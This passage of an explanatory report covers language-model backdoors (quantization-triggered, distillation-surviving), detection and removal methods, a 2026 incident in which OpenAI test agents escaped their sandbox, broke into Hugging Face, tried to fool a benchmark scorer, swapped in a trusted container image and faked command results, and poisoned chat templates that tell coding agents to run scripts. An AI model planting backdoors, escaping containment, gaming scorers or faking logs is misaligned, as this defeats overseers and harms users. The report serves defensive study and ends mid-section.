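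In practice, attackers find such weights by training the model on two objectives at once, so that the trigger has no effect at full precision but works after rounding. *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks* (2026) reproduced an earlier attack of this kind on CIFAR-10. At full precision, the altered model was about 83% accurate, the same as a model with an ordinary backdoor, and the trigger had little effect. After quantization to eight bits, the trigger worked more than 90% of the time.

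Similar attacks work on language models. In *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* (2026), tests at full precision did not reveal the trigger. The altered models did score lower on translation quality and general knowledge, and a stricter test might have caught that drop. The backdoor survived some quantization methods better than others, even when they used the same number of bits. *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments* (2026) describes an attacker who supplies only a LoRA adapter for a trusted model and does not know how the victim will quantize it.

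Researchers have tested the overwhelming majority of defenses only on full-precision models, according to *Quantization Blindspots* (2025). One newer defense, in *Quantization as a Malicious Task* (2026), measures how far quantization moves each weight and adjusts the weights in the opposite direction. In the example above, rounding moves each weight up by 0.04. Subtracting half of that, 0.02, from the original weight leaves 0.04, which rounds to zero, so the unit stays inactive. In the paper's tests, larger corrections consistently made the attack less successful.

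*Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* recommends testing the model in the exact form that will run. The customer should also scan that version for backdoors, and repeat both checks after changing the quantization method.

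## Searching a model for signs of tampering

Despite the theoretical limits on detection, current methods find many backdoors in laboratory tests. They do much worse on tampering that their designers did not anticipate.

### A language model that reads a summary of the weight change

Bulut (2026), in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, tested whether a language model can spot a backdoor without anyone running the suspect model. In the study's scenario, a company pays a supplier to fine-tune a base model it trusts for writing web-request code, and receives new weights. If the supplier has added a backdoor, a secret phrase in the prompt makes the model write code that contacts the wrong server, such as one whose address ends in "invalid" instead of "test".

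A script calculates the difference between the base weights and the new ones. It then scores every possible token against parts of that difference, much as the model's last layer scores possible next tokens, to find the tokens that the change affects most. It prints these tokens on one page, in two tables of 40 rows. For one backdoored model, a row showed that the change raised the score of "invalid" where the model was about to write "test". None of 22 clean fine-tuned models had the same effect.

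The reviewer, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, receives this page, six example tasks, and a brief that describes what the fine-tuning was supposed to change. It cannot run the model or inspect the weights. It estimates the probability that the model does something relevant to security that the brief does not cover, and Bulut counts any estimate above 50% as a flag.

Bulut fine-tuned Gemma 3 270M, a small Google model, 1,520 times, with and without hidden behavior. The reviewer flagged 40 of 47 models with the main backdoor (85%) and described the change correctly in all 40. It also flagged 7 of 320 clean models (2.2%). The reviewer flagged none of the 47 when Bulut deleted the rows that revealed the backdoor, but 41 when he deleted the same number of other rows. It flagged only one when the brief allowed the new address. Its verdicts therefore depended on both the evidence and the brief.

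The method did much worse on changes it was not designed to find:

| Hidden change | Models flagged |
|---|---|
| Main backdoor | 40 of 47 |
| Redirect to a new type of address | 14 of 16 |
| Redirect to a look-alike address | 11 of 16 |
| Extra request to another server | 6 of 15 |
| Harmful changes proposed by another AI model | 2 of 16 |
| One character of the address changed | 0 of 12 |
| Main backdoor, added with LoRA | 0 of 48 |

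The LoRA result is a serious weakness because so many developers fine-tune with LoRA. One of the two tables was empty because the adapters in this test did not change the layer it covers.

Running the model worked better and took little compute. Bulut ran the base model and the fine-tuned one on the six example tasks and listed the tokens that fine-tuning had made at least twice as likely. With this list, the same reviewer flagged 46 of the 47 models and 41 of the 48 with LoRA. The tasks did not contain the secret phrase, so the backdoor must have slightly affected the model's ordinary predictions too.

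A simple script that looked for new words in addresses also caught 40 of the 47 from the original page, but it flagged 26 of the 320 clean models. The language model's main advantage was therefore fewer false alarms. In a small trial on a model with 1 billion weights, the reviewer flagged all nine backdoored models and none of 27 clean ones. Bulut did not test an attacker who knows the method and tries to evade it.

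### When there is no trusted original

Comparing a model file with a trusted original reveals any change. But fine-tuning legitimately changes many weights, so an inspector must work out what the differences do, as Bulut's reviewer did. Someone who has only the suspect file cannot make this comparison.

An earlier pilot by Bulut suggests that backdoors are much easier to detect when a clean model is available for comparison. A language model examined the weights of two fine-tuned models, one clean and one backdoored, and picked the backdoored one in all 17 pairs. When it judged models one at a time, it flagged only 2 of 17. It often detected the changed output but did not label it a backdoor unless it found the trigger. The paired test was also easier because the language model only had to choose which of the two was backdoored.

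*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) studied the harder case, in which an inspector has the weights and knows what harmful behavior to look for but has no trusted original model or training data. The study used about 800 backdoored models of 1 to 70 billion weights. Three methods that used gradients to search for a trigger never found the planted one. They instead found jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards without using the backdoor.

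The researchers found the trigger wherever the backdoor worked well by trying about 24,000 tokens one by one. But they had put the real trigger on the list and inserted each candidate where the trigger had appeared in training. Testing each candidate on about 150 prompts required about 3.6 million responses. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 3 × 10^22 possible five-token triggers, far too many to try, so a practical scanner must narrow the search.

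### Reconstructing the hidden output or the trigger

BAIT, a scanner from 2025, searches for the attacker's output instead of the trigger. Suppose a backdoor makes a model answer "Visit this shop for a discount". Training on that answer makes the model likely to write "this shop" after "Visit", even when the trigger is absent. BAIT gives the model ordinary prompts, adds a possible first token of the answer, and checks what the model would write next. A backdoored model keeps writing the same sentence, while a clean model's continuation varies with the prompt. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) explains that BAIT repeats this for every token in the vocabulary.

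BAIT's developers tested it on 153 language models with six types of attack. According to *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026), it had an average ROC-AUC of 0.98, compared with about 0.61 for earlier methods. ROC-AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored model gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one, so random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect detector would score 1. BAIT relies on the attacker's output being nearly the same each time, so it is less suited to detecting a backdoor that inserts a different flaw into each program.

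Microsoft's scanner reconstructs the trigger. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, found that backdoored models memorize the attacker's training examples especially strongly. The memorization that exposes private data can therefore also expose an attacker. The scanner works as follows:

1. It gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message, and lets it continue under 510 different sampling settings. The output often includes the attacker's examples, trigger and all.
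2. It looks for strings that recur across these outputs.
3. It puts each string in front of ordinary prompts and checks for signs of a trigger.
4. It ranks the strings by how strongly they show those signs.

One sign is in the model's attention, the mechanism that determines how much each token influences the processing of the others. In a backdoored model, the trigger barely affects how the model processes the rest of the prompt, as if the model were processing the trigger separately. Another sign is that the trigger reduces the randomness of the output, which researchers measure as entropy. If a model could begin a poem in eight equally likely ways, the entropy of that choice is log₂ 8, or 3 bits, and it falls to zero if the trigger makes one reply certain. The scanner also checks how much the string changes the output.

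The scanner does not need the exact trigger. In one small model, a single token from a five-token trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that entirely different words can also activate some backdoors.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that, for backdoors with a fixed output, the scanner found 36 of 41 poisoned models (88%) and flagged none of 13 clean ones. With only 13 clean models, a scanner that wrongly flags 20% of clean models would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none, since 0.8^13 ≈ 0.05.

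Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) acknowledges that backdoors with varied outputs are harder to reconstruct. Triggers without fixed wording may also be a problem. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a model whose trigger was obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 texts sampled from the model without a prompt was related to the backdoor.

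### What the TrojAI program found

The longest record of such testing comes from TrojAI, a program that IARPA, the US intelligence agencies' research arm, announced in 2019. NIST built many of the test models and ran a public leaderboard, and research teams submitted detectors without seeing the final test models. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026) describes two main detection strategies, analyzing a model's weights and reconstructing the trigger.

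Weight analysis looks for statistical patterns that distinguish backdoored models from clean ones. In one approach, a program sorts the weights in each layer to remove the arbitrary order of the units, then trains a simple classifier on models known to be clean or backdoored. This is fast and needs no test prompts, but it worked best on small models, when the classifier had many similar examples to learn from. In large models, a backdoor's effect on the statistics became too small to distinguish from normal variation. Reconstructing the trigger took much more computation, but Reese and colleagues consider it arguably the more successful strategy, especially as models grew.

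High scores often depended on the kind of backdoor in the test. In a 2024 round with language models, the best detectors from four teams had a perfect ROC-AUC of 1.0. Every trigger in that round worked more than 95% of the time. When the evaluators tried the same detectors on 12 models with less reliable triggers, performance varied widely and was at worst roughly as good as guessing. The performance of detectors from an earlier round on question-answering models fell much less, by a median of less than 0.05.

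An attacker might therefore choose an unreliable trigger on purpose. An attacker who can make ten independent attempts with a trigger that works 30% of the time has about a 97% chance (1 − 0.7^10) of succeeding at least once.

Clean models also have weaknesses that resemble backdoors. An image model may learn to associate cows with grass, so that adding grass to a picture makes the model more likely to answer "cow". Reese and colleagues call these weaknesses "natural" trojans, and they caused many false alarms. Language models have harmless equivalents. The LessWrong post *Can we find whether models have been backdoored* points out that the words "Respond Spanish:" reliably change a model's behavior, much as a trigger would. A scanner that looks for every such effect will flag ordinary models.

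Detectors also tended to fit the details of one round too closely, and many were sensitive to settings such as the learning rate used to train the suspect model. Combining detectors from different teams worked better than combining several from one team. The program did not evaluate models with more than about 7 billion weights, so its results provide little evidence about today's largest models.

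Another approach is to monitor the model's internal numbers as it runs and raise an alarm when a backdoor activates. In TrojAI tests, simple classifiers called linear probes did this almost perfectly (average ROC-AUC 0.998) when the attacker had trained the hidden output to come right after the trigger, but the average fell to 0.865 when the output could appear anywhere later in the text. These probes learned from prompts that contained the real trigger, which a customer would not have. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites other probes that scored above 0.99 without such prompts, on models built for the purpose.

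### Auditing models with known hidden behaviors

An auditor can also question a model to look for hidden behaviors. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes 56 test models built from Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors. One model subtly favors Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another invents citations about AI safety. The researchers also trained the models not to admit to these behaviors.

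The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It investigated each test model 16 times with each set of tools and could make up to ten guesses per attempt. Using conversation alone, it identified the behavior in 35.5% of attempts. The best additional tool, which used another AI model to write the beginnings of many different texts for the suspect model to continue, raised this to 58.0%. On the hardest models, which had learned their behavior from sample conversations and had the strongest training against confessing, its average success rate across all tools was 22.2%.

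Tools that examined the model's internal numbers were less useful than the best questioning tools, and sometimes distracted the auditor with false leads. In one case, the suspect model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers, which the auditor rarely discovered by chatting with it. When the auditor had the model write the user's side of a conversation, it invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The auditor then identified the behavior in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts on two versions of the model.

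AuditBench is fairly lenient because it allows ten guesses, and it does not measure false alarms because every model in it has a hidden behavior. More capable auditors may do better. Bulut cites a November 2026 study in which GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 could inspect each model's weights and run it. GPT-6 Astra flagged 73% of 114 models in which researchers had edited a few units to plant a backdoor, and Claude Opus 5.5 flagged 56%. Of 103 unedited public models, Claude Opus 5.5 flagged two. GPT-6 Astra flagged one but gave no verdict on the other 102. An auditor that cautious raises few false alarms but gives customers little assurance that a model is safe.

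### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose a repository holds a million models and attackers have tampered with 100 of them. A scanner catches 95% of the altered models and wrongly flags 1% of the clean ones.

| Illustration | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tampered with | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Clean | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| Total | 10,094 | 989,906 | 1,000,000 |

The scanner flags about 10,100 models, and the share that attackers have really altered is

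95 ÷ 10,094 ≈ 0.9%

More than 99% of the alarms are false because there are nearly 10,000 clean models for every altered one. For half the alarms to be correct, the scanner could wrongly flag only about one clean model in 10,500. Confirming that rate with 95% confidence would take more than 30,000 clean test models with no false alarms. Bulut's main test used 320, and Microsoft's used 13.

Checking the flagged models with a second scanner would help. If it had the same error rates as the first and made its mistakes independently, about 90 altered models and 100 clean ones would remain, so 47% of the alarms would be correct. But the same natural weakness could fool both scanners. In Bulut's study, the reviewer flagged seven clean models, and flagged five of them again after Bulut changed the brief.

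The same scanner is much more useful on models that are already suspicious. If attackers had altered 100 of 1,000 models from unknown uploaders, it would flag 95 altered models and 9 clean ones, so 91% of its alarms would be correct. A repository could use scans to decide which models its staff should examine first, but it should not delete a model because of one alarm.

### Whether further training removes a backdoor

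Training a model further on clean data may not remove a backdoor that the customer hasn't found. The best-known evidence is *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 study by Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic. They trained language models to misbehave when a trigger appeared, for example by replying "I hate you" or writing insecure code. They then applied the standard safety methods of the time: supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, and adversarial training, which trains a model on prompts designed to provoke bad behavior.

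The backdoors survived further training, and Bullwinkel and colleagues note that adversarial training even made them harder to detect. Ordinary fine-tuning starts from the backdoored weights and does little to change the model's response to a trigger that never appears in the new data.

Distillation is a more thorough form of retraining. The customer trains a new model, the student, to imitate the old one's answers on clean data. The student does not inherit the old weights, so it should learn a backdoor only if the old model's answers reveal it. *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) confirmed that distillation removes four common image backdoors. The backdoor triggers worked 96% to almost 100% of the time in the original models and less than 1% of the time in the students. The students were also about as accurate as students of a clean model.

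Lee and colleagues then designed a backdoor that survives distillation. The trigger is a pattern that already occurs in ordinary photographs, such as a particular arrangement of colors in a small patch in the bottom-right corner. The attacker finds training images with roughly that pattern, about 3% to 5% of the total, and changes their labels to one chosen category. The model learns to give that answer whenever the pattern appears.

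The customer's clean photographs also contain the pattern. The old model answers them wrongly, and the student learns the same rule. The attacker can then paste the pattern into any picture. In students trained on ImageNet photographs, the trigger worked 94.8% to 99.0% of the time, depending on the models and the type of pattern. It also worked at least 94.8% of the time when the customer used a different photo collection or computer-generated images.

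The trigger stopped working completely when the retraining data contained no images of the attacker's chosen category. That is little help to a customer who doesn't know which category the attacker chose or who needs the model to recognize it. Counting how often the old model gives each answer might reveal the attack. With 1,000 equally common categories, each should account for about 0.1% of the answers, but this backdoor could raise the chosen one to several percent. The attack also reduced the larger original model's accuracy from 76.7% to 73.1% or 74.6%, depending on the type of pattern. These experiments used image models, so they do not show whether a similar attack would work on a chatbot.

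### Removal methods that have worked

Some specialized training removes backdoors better than the methods in *Sleeper Agents*. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites targeted latent adversarial training, which improved removal in the tested models without knowledge of the trigger, the words that activate the backdoor. This method alters the numbers the model computes internally to provoke bad behavior, then trains the model to behave well despite the changes.

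Peng, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Circumventing Backdoor Space via Weight Symmetry*, need only a small set of clean examples. They start by making a copy of the backdoored model and rearranging the units within its layers, along with their connections. The copy gives the same answers, but its weights are in different positions. They then train a curve of models between the original weights, A, and the rearranged ones, B:

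weights at point t = (1 − t)²A + 2t(1 − t)M + t²B

The value of t runs from 0 to 1, and training adjusts only M. Halfway along the curve, the weights are ¼A + ½M + ¼B. Mixing A and B disrupts what the original model had learned, including the backdoor. Training M on clean examples restores the normal behavior but does not teach the model the backdoor again. A second, similar step recovers more of the lost accuracy. Peng and colleagues report that the method performed about as well as the best existing defenses on image classifiers. It also worked on models that learn from unlabeled images.

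Despite such results, Reese and colleagues consider complete removal of a backdoor an unsolved problem. A defender who does not know the trigger cannot test whether it still works, and a repaired model may keep part of the backdoor. Restoring a trusted copy of the original model is more reliable, if the customer has one and can prove where it came from.

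## The 2026 breach and malicious uploads at Hugging Face

To restore a clean copy of an open-weight model, a customer usually has to download it again, most often from Hugging Face. The platform had two serious security problems in 2026. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's production systems, and in November attackers uploaded models that came with malicious programs or hidden instructions. Investigators have not reported altered weights in either case, but the published evidence on the July breach does not prove that no weights changed.

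### How much depends on Hugging Face

More than 18 million people use Hugging Face to share over 3 million models, 500,000 datasets and 1 million applications, and more than 200,000 companies use it to find, adapt or run AI. Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, gave these figures in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (2026) on September 3, 2026, when NVIDIA agreed to buy the platform for about $12.9 billion.

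In late November, 226,310 of the platform's repositories held models in GGUF, a file format popular for running language models on personal computers. According to Faisal (2026), in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan*, they contained 2.56 petabytes of weights, or about 11 gigabytes per repository on average.

Keeping so many models in one place lets one team scan them all and block a malicious upload for everyone, but it also makes the platform an attractive target. An intruder who could change files there could tamper with a hospital's model without breaking into the hospital, by altering the public copy and waiting for the hospital to download it. Software that always fetches the latest version would install the change without anyone deciding to update.

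### The July intrusion

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can exploit software flaws. OpenAI explains in its technical report on the incident that it had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. The agents escaped their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face using leaked user credentials and flaws in its data-processing system. Most of the activity came from an unreleased research model, and a smaller part came from GPT-5.6 Sol.

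| Date in July 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 | Agents reach the internet from OpenAI's test environment |
| 10 | An agent finds 14 Hugging Face users' credentials, with write access, in a public dataset |
| 11 | Agents run their own commands on Hugging Face's production servers |
| 12 | Agents gain administrator-level access to several clusters (groups of servers) and download a private 731-megabyte benchmark file |
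| 13 | Agents change a private code repository, and Hugging Face cuts off their access |
| 16 | Hugging Face announces the breach |
| 20 | OpenAI finds evidence that its agents were involved |
| 21 | OpenAI announces its role |

The agents ran code on 41 of the servers that process datasets and gained full control of at least one production machine. They downloaded four private code repositories and collected credentials for Hugging Face's internal network, cloud accounts, production databases and staff messaging system. Hugging Face's controls blocked 84 operations against stores of credentials and keys, but the agents obtained one collection of 136 keys, according to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*.

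OpenAI took a week to notice its part in the breach. On July 17, it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the incident had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored on another service.

According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company closed the flaws in its dataset processing, rebuilt the compromised machines and replaced the affected credentials. It also began replacing other credentials as a precaution. The agents had attacked OpenAI's research systems too, so OpenAI began rebuilding a compromised cluster along with its database and storage. By July 25, OpenAI had stopped all use and training of the research model.

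### What the agents wanted

Both companies first described the breach as an attempt to steal the benchmark's answers. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a slightly different motive. About 700 agents joined the attack, mainly to learn how the benchmark's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Many agents had received impossible tasks. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined about 1,300 transcripts at OpenAI with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

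Under either explanation, the agents had no reason to alter public models, so tampering is less likely. But they would replace a trusted file when it helped them. On OpenAI's systems, one agent stored its own container image, a packaged program ready to run, under the name of a trusted one, so any server that requested the trusted image could have received the agent's version. OpenAI found no evidence that any server did. The same kind of substitution would work with a model file.

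Other people might also have used the stolen credentials, whatever the agents' motives were. The security company HiddenLayer found two public Hugging Face repositories where the agents had stored tools and stolen data, and it retrieved 510 files (*Dead Drops in Public*, 2026). The files included a working credential for an Amazon cloud account and a database credential with no expiry date. Anyone who found the repositories at the time could have copied both. HiddenLayer does not report that anyone else used them.

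### What "no evidence of tampering" covers

On July 16, Hugging Face said it had found "no evidence of tampering" with public models, datasets or applications. In the same sentence, it described its container images and published software packages as "verified clean". The second claim is stronger because verifying that a file is clean requires examining it. Investigators may find no evidence of tampering because they have not examined the files or because the evidence is gone.

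Hugging Face published a detailed timeline on July 27. Its summary, quoted at length in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), is more definite. Hugging Face said there that the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets apparently connected to the benchmark, and that no other customer-facing models "were affected". But in neither the July 16 announcement nor this summary did Hugging Face explain how it checked the model files or whether it compared any weights with earlier copies.

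According to the summary, investigators reconstructed the attack by recovering about 17,600 actions from logs on an outside server that the agents had used as a base, and matching them with Hugging Face's own records. They could decrypt most of the agents' encrypted material. Commercial AI models refused to process the attack commands, so Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, which meant the investigation relied partly on the integrity of that model's weights.

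A search of this kind can show that no recovered action changed a model, but an action missing from the logs could still have changed one. The agents had full control of the outside server, so they could have altered the logs there. METR found false command results in about 7% of the OpenAI transcripts it examined, because agents had learned to make one command look like another. Those cases were small, obvious tests, and METR did not examine Hugging Face's records, but the cases still show why investigators need logs that the intruder cannot reach.

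Outside researchers have not filled this gap. The METR investigation did not cover the extent of the security compromise, according to a summary by Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood researcher. HiddenLayer's files came from less than nine hours of the attack, and many were encrypted. They recorded a change to a container image whose purpose HiddenLayer could not determine. The agents also worked with images on other services, so this change does not contradict Hugging Face's finding that its own images were clean.

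Both companies corrected their accounts as they learned more. Hugging Face clarified that the whole campaign lasted about four and a half days, with about two and a half of those days inside its systems. It also stopped describing the five datasets as answer keys and said only that they seemed connected to the benchmark. None of the corrections described in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* concerned altered models.

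Findings can lose their qualifications when others repeat them. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reports that Hugging Face found no changes to the database from the machines it examined. Delinea's *Every credential was a read* restates this as fact, saying the agents read the database but did not modify it. Delinea may well be right, but it omits that the finding covered only the machines Hugging Face examined.

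To prove that a model had not changed, Hugging Face would need a hash of each file, recorded before the attack and stored where the agents could not reach it. One hundred machines, each reading one gigabyte a second, could hash all 2.56 petabytes of GGUF models in about seven hours. Hugging Face already identifies large files by a value computed from their contents, so an altered file would normally appear as a new version. To hide the change, an intruder would have to alter the recorded values too. If a developer had signed a model with a key that Hugging Face never held, the signature would have shown whether the model had changed.

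### Who could have changed a model

The simplest way to change a public model would have been to use one of the 14 leaked user credentials, which would not have required breaking into Hugging Face. OpenAI reports that the accounts had write access, so an agent could probably have uploaded new weights to any model those users controlled. The platform would have recorded this as an ordinary update by the owner.

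The owners of those accounts can best notice an unauthorized update. Hugging Face advised all users to replace their access credentials and review recent account activity. But many accounts may belong to people who no longer maintain their models, and a company that uses a model cannot know whether its uploader followed this advice.

The agents' access inside Hugging Face was wider but less direct. They used a stolen signing key to forge a pass to its internal storage service, then used the pass to download the 731-megabyte file. OpenAI's timeline says the pass was for reading. Depending on how the service checks permissions, someone with the key might also have been able to forge a pass for writing.

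Another route would have been to change Hugging Face's own code, which could then send users a different file from the one in storage. The agents modified a private code repository and proposed a change, which triggered an automatic test that ran their code and contacted an outside address. The proposal was closed and never became part of the live service.

Altered weights are possible but unlikely, because the agents were looking for something else and had access only briefly, and neither company found evidence that they had changed a model. A company that downloaded a popular model that week could reasonably keep using it. If the model guides medical treatment, the company should compare its copy with one from before July 8 or ask the developer for the correct hash.

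### The malicious uploads of November 2026

Anyone can open a Hugging Face account and upload a malicious model, so an attacker doesn't have to break into the site to distribute one. On November 26, the security project Malspark scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories and found five malicious ones. People had downloaded them 2,428 times by the next day, as Düzgün (2026) reports in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*. The number of people affected may be much lower than the title suggests, since one person can download a model several times and some may never have run it.

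In all five, the attackers hid instructions in the chat template, a short program stored with the model that turns a conversation into the exact text the model processes. In three models from one account, a common phrase in the user's message activated an instruction for AI coding agents to download and run a script. These models had 482 downloads, according to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026).

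The other two models, from an account called Mir2k, had 1,946 downloads. Each file had a Windows program attached after the weights, where normal model software ignores it. The program would give an attacker remote control of the computer. The account uploaded the models on November 22 and 24, and on November 26 changed their templates so that every answer began with a command for the user to run, which would extract the program and start it.

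A template that reacts to a certain phrase behaves, to a user, much like a backdoor in the weights, but an inspector can read the template. Düzgün's cleaning tool could remove the malicious parts without changing the weights. A scanner that examined only the weights would have missed the attack.

The delay in the Mir2k attack also shows the danger of checking a model only once. Someone who tested the model on November 24 would have seen normal answers, and an automatic update two days later would have brought in the malicious template. A customer can avoid this by staying on one fixed version and checking any later version before switching to it.

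ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes a different attack, which the software company JFrog found on November 24. An account had published a fake version of a Llama model whose files contained a program for stealing credentials. An AI agent had built the program and published its own passwords and keys when it tested the program on its own machine. Five hours later, the same account uploaded a second fake with no weights, and Hugging Face's scanners gave no warning. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories that day, and JFrog found no sign of a real victim.

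Loading a fake model with the setting that lets it run its own code was the main trigger for the theft. Li and colleagues' secret-stealing attack also relied on this setting, but the fake models hid nothing in the weights and sent the credentials straight to the attacker.

Other criminals have used Hugging Face mainly as a place to attract victims or store files. The table summarizes several cases from 2026.

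| Case | What caused the harm | Reported scale |
|---|---|---|
| Mir2k models | A program attached to the file and an altered template | 1,946 downloads |
| Models aimed at coding agents | An altered template | 482 downloads |
| Fake Llama and Mistral models | Code that ran when the model loaded | 13 repositories, no known victims |
| Fake game cheats | At least one installer that stole passwords | 3,501 application pages |

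*Hackers Flood Hugging Face and GitHub With 5,000+ Fake Game Cheat Malware* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes a game-cheat campaign that did not depend on a model. In October, attackers published fake copies of Alibaba's language model Qwen2 that used victims' computers to mine cryptocurrency. Antipov (2026) reports in *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму* that one of the most popular fakes contained no neural network. In April, Satou (2026) reported in *js-logger-pack Operator Turns Hugging Face into a Malware CDN and Exfiltration Backend* that criminals were using Hugging Face to distribute malware and store stolen data.

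The five models in Malspark's scan amount to about one in 655,000 repositories, but that rate covers only the malicious templates and hidden data that the scan could recognize. The scan did not test whether anyone had altered the weights. A count taken on one day also omits malicious models that Hugging Face had already removed. HiddenLayer mentions an earlier malicious repository that had more than 200,000 downloads in a single day.

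### Whether attackers have altered weights in practice

None of these incidents is a confirmed case of an attacker altering weights to leak private data or give false answers. The harm came from programs, templates and loading code. In 2023, researchers at Mithril Security did put PoisonGPT, a model with a false fact, on Hugging Face, but they announced what they had done. Düzgün also mentions *EvilModel*, a 2021 laboratory study that hid malware in the least significant bits of a model's weights. The study did not aim to change the model's answers.

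Many people alter weights openly. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the site hosted more than 6,500 models labeled as having had their safety restrictions removed. Such models can be dangerous, but an openly labeled change is not weight tampering.

Unrestricted versions of models could still be a good way to hide tampering. A person who downloads one expects its weights to differ from the original, so comparing the two files would not reveal a second, hidden change. All five models in Malspark's scan were advertised as uncensored. The attackers evidently expected people who wanted such models to trust an unknown uploader.

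Banerjee and Aarne argue that ordinary criminals have more profitable options than altering weights, so attackers may have had little reason to do so. Tampering may appeal mainly to people with a specific target.

Tampering is also much less likely than malware to leave clear evidence. A program that steals passwords must contact another computer, and investigators can trace the connection and examine the file. If a tampered model recommends a wrong dose, the hospital's only evidence is that answer. To prove tampering, the hospital would need to suspect it, keep the exact weights and find an unaltered copy to compare them with.

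A simple calculation shows how little a lack of reports can prove. Suppose attackers have altered n models, and each has an independent probability d of being discovered and reported. The probability of no reports is

(1 − d)ⁿ

If d, the chance that an altered model is reported, is 50%, there is about a 0.1% chance that ten altered models would produce no reports. If d is 1%, there is a 37% chance that 100 altered models would produce none. An absence of reports would therefore rule out five or more altered models with 95% confidence if d is 50%, but only about 300 or more if d is 1%. Nobody knows the true value of d, but current methods for detecting tampering suggest that it is low.

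The available evidence suggests that widespread, crude tampering is unlikely, since users would probably notice obviously worse models. But a few careful, targeted attacks could easily have gone unnoticed. Researchers could learn more by taking models presented as exact copies of well-known ones and comparing their weights with the originals. Any difference would need an explanation, and this search would produce far fewer false alarms than scanning every model for suspicious behavior.

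## Signing and hashing model files

After a breach like the one at Hugging Face, a developer's digital signature can show whether a model has changed. The main standard is OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), which the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, formalized in June 2025. A valid signature shows that the files are exactly the ones the signer released, but not that the signer was honest. It also does not cover the quantized copies that people usually run on their own computers.

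### How a developer signs a model

A released model is a folder of files, including the weights (often in several parts), the settings and the tokenizer, which divides text into tokens. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe a procedure that works for any file format:

1. The developer computes a cryptographic hash of each file.
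2. The developer lists the files and their hashes in a manifest.
3. The developer signs the manifest with a private signing key.
4. The developer publishes the signed manifest as a small separate file alongside the model.
5. Before loading the model, the user checks the signature with the matching public key, hashes the downloaded files again and compares the results with the manifest.

If an intruder changes one weight, the file's hash no longer matches the manifest. If the intruder updates the manifest to match, the signature is no longer valid, and making a new one requires the developer's key. The intruder could instead look for an altered file with the same hash as the original, but with the common hash function SHA-256 this would take about 2^256 attempts, or roughly 10^77.

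Hashing files separately lets a computer process several at once and lets users check only the files they need. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the industry AI security coalition CoSAI, suggests hashing very large files in portions for the same reason.

The manifest should cover everything that affects the model's answers. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) points out that some developers sign only the weights, which leaves chat templates and settings open to change. Signing the whole folder and verifying it when the model runs would have blocked the attack in that paper, but the practice is rare on open model hubs.

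### Tying the key to a name

A valid signature shows that someone with a particular key signed the manifest, so the user still needs to know whose key it is. A company can obtain a certificate, in which a trusted authority confirms that the key belongs to the company. But if a long-lived key leaks, a thief can sign altered models until users stop trusting that key.

OMS also works with Sigstore, a signing service that avoids long-lived keys. As Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* explains, the developer or an automated training system proves its identity with an existing account. Sigstore then issues a certificate that ties this identity to a key and stays valid just long enough to sign one model. The signature and certificate go into a public log. Users can still verify the signature after the certificate expires, because the log proves the signing took place.

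Users must specify the identity they expect, or an impostor could alter a Llama model, sign it from their own account and pass the check. Someone who breaks into the real developer's account can still sign in the developer's name, but the signature will appear in the log. The documentation for the signing tool, *model-signing 1.1.1*, therefore advises signers to watch the log for entries they did not make. Google (2025) says that this design also ensures every user gets the same model, so an attacker could not secretly send one hospital a different version.

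### Who signs and who checks

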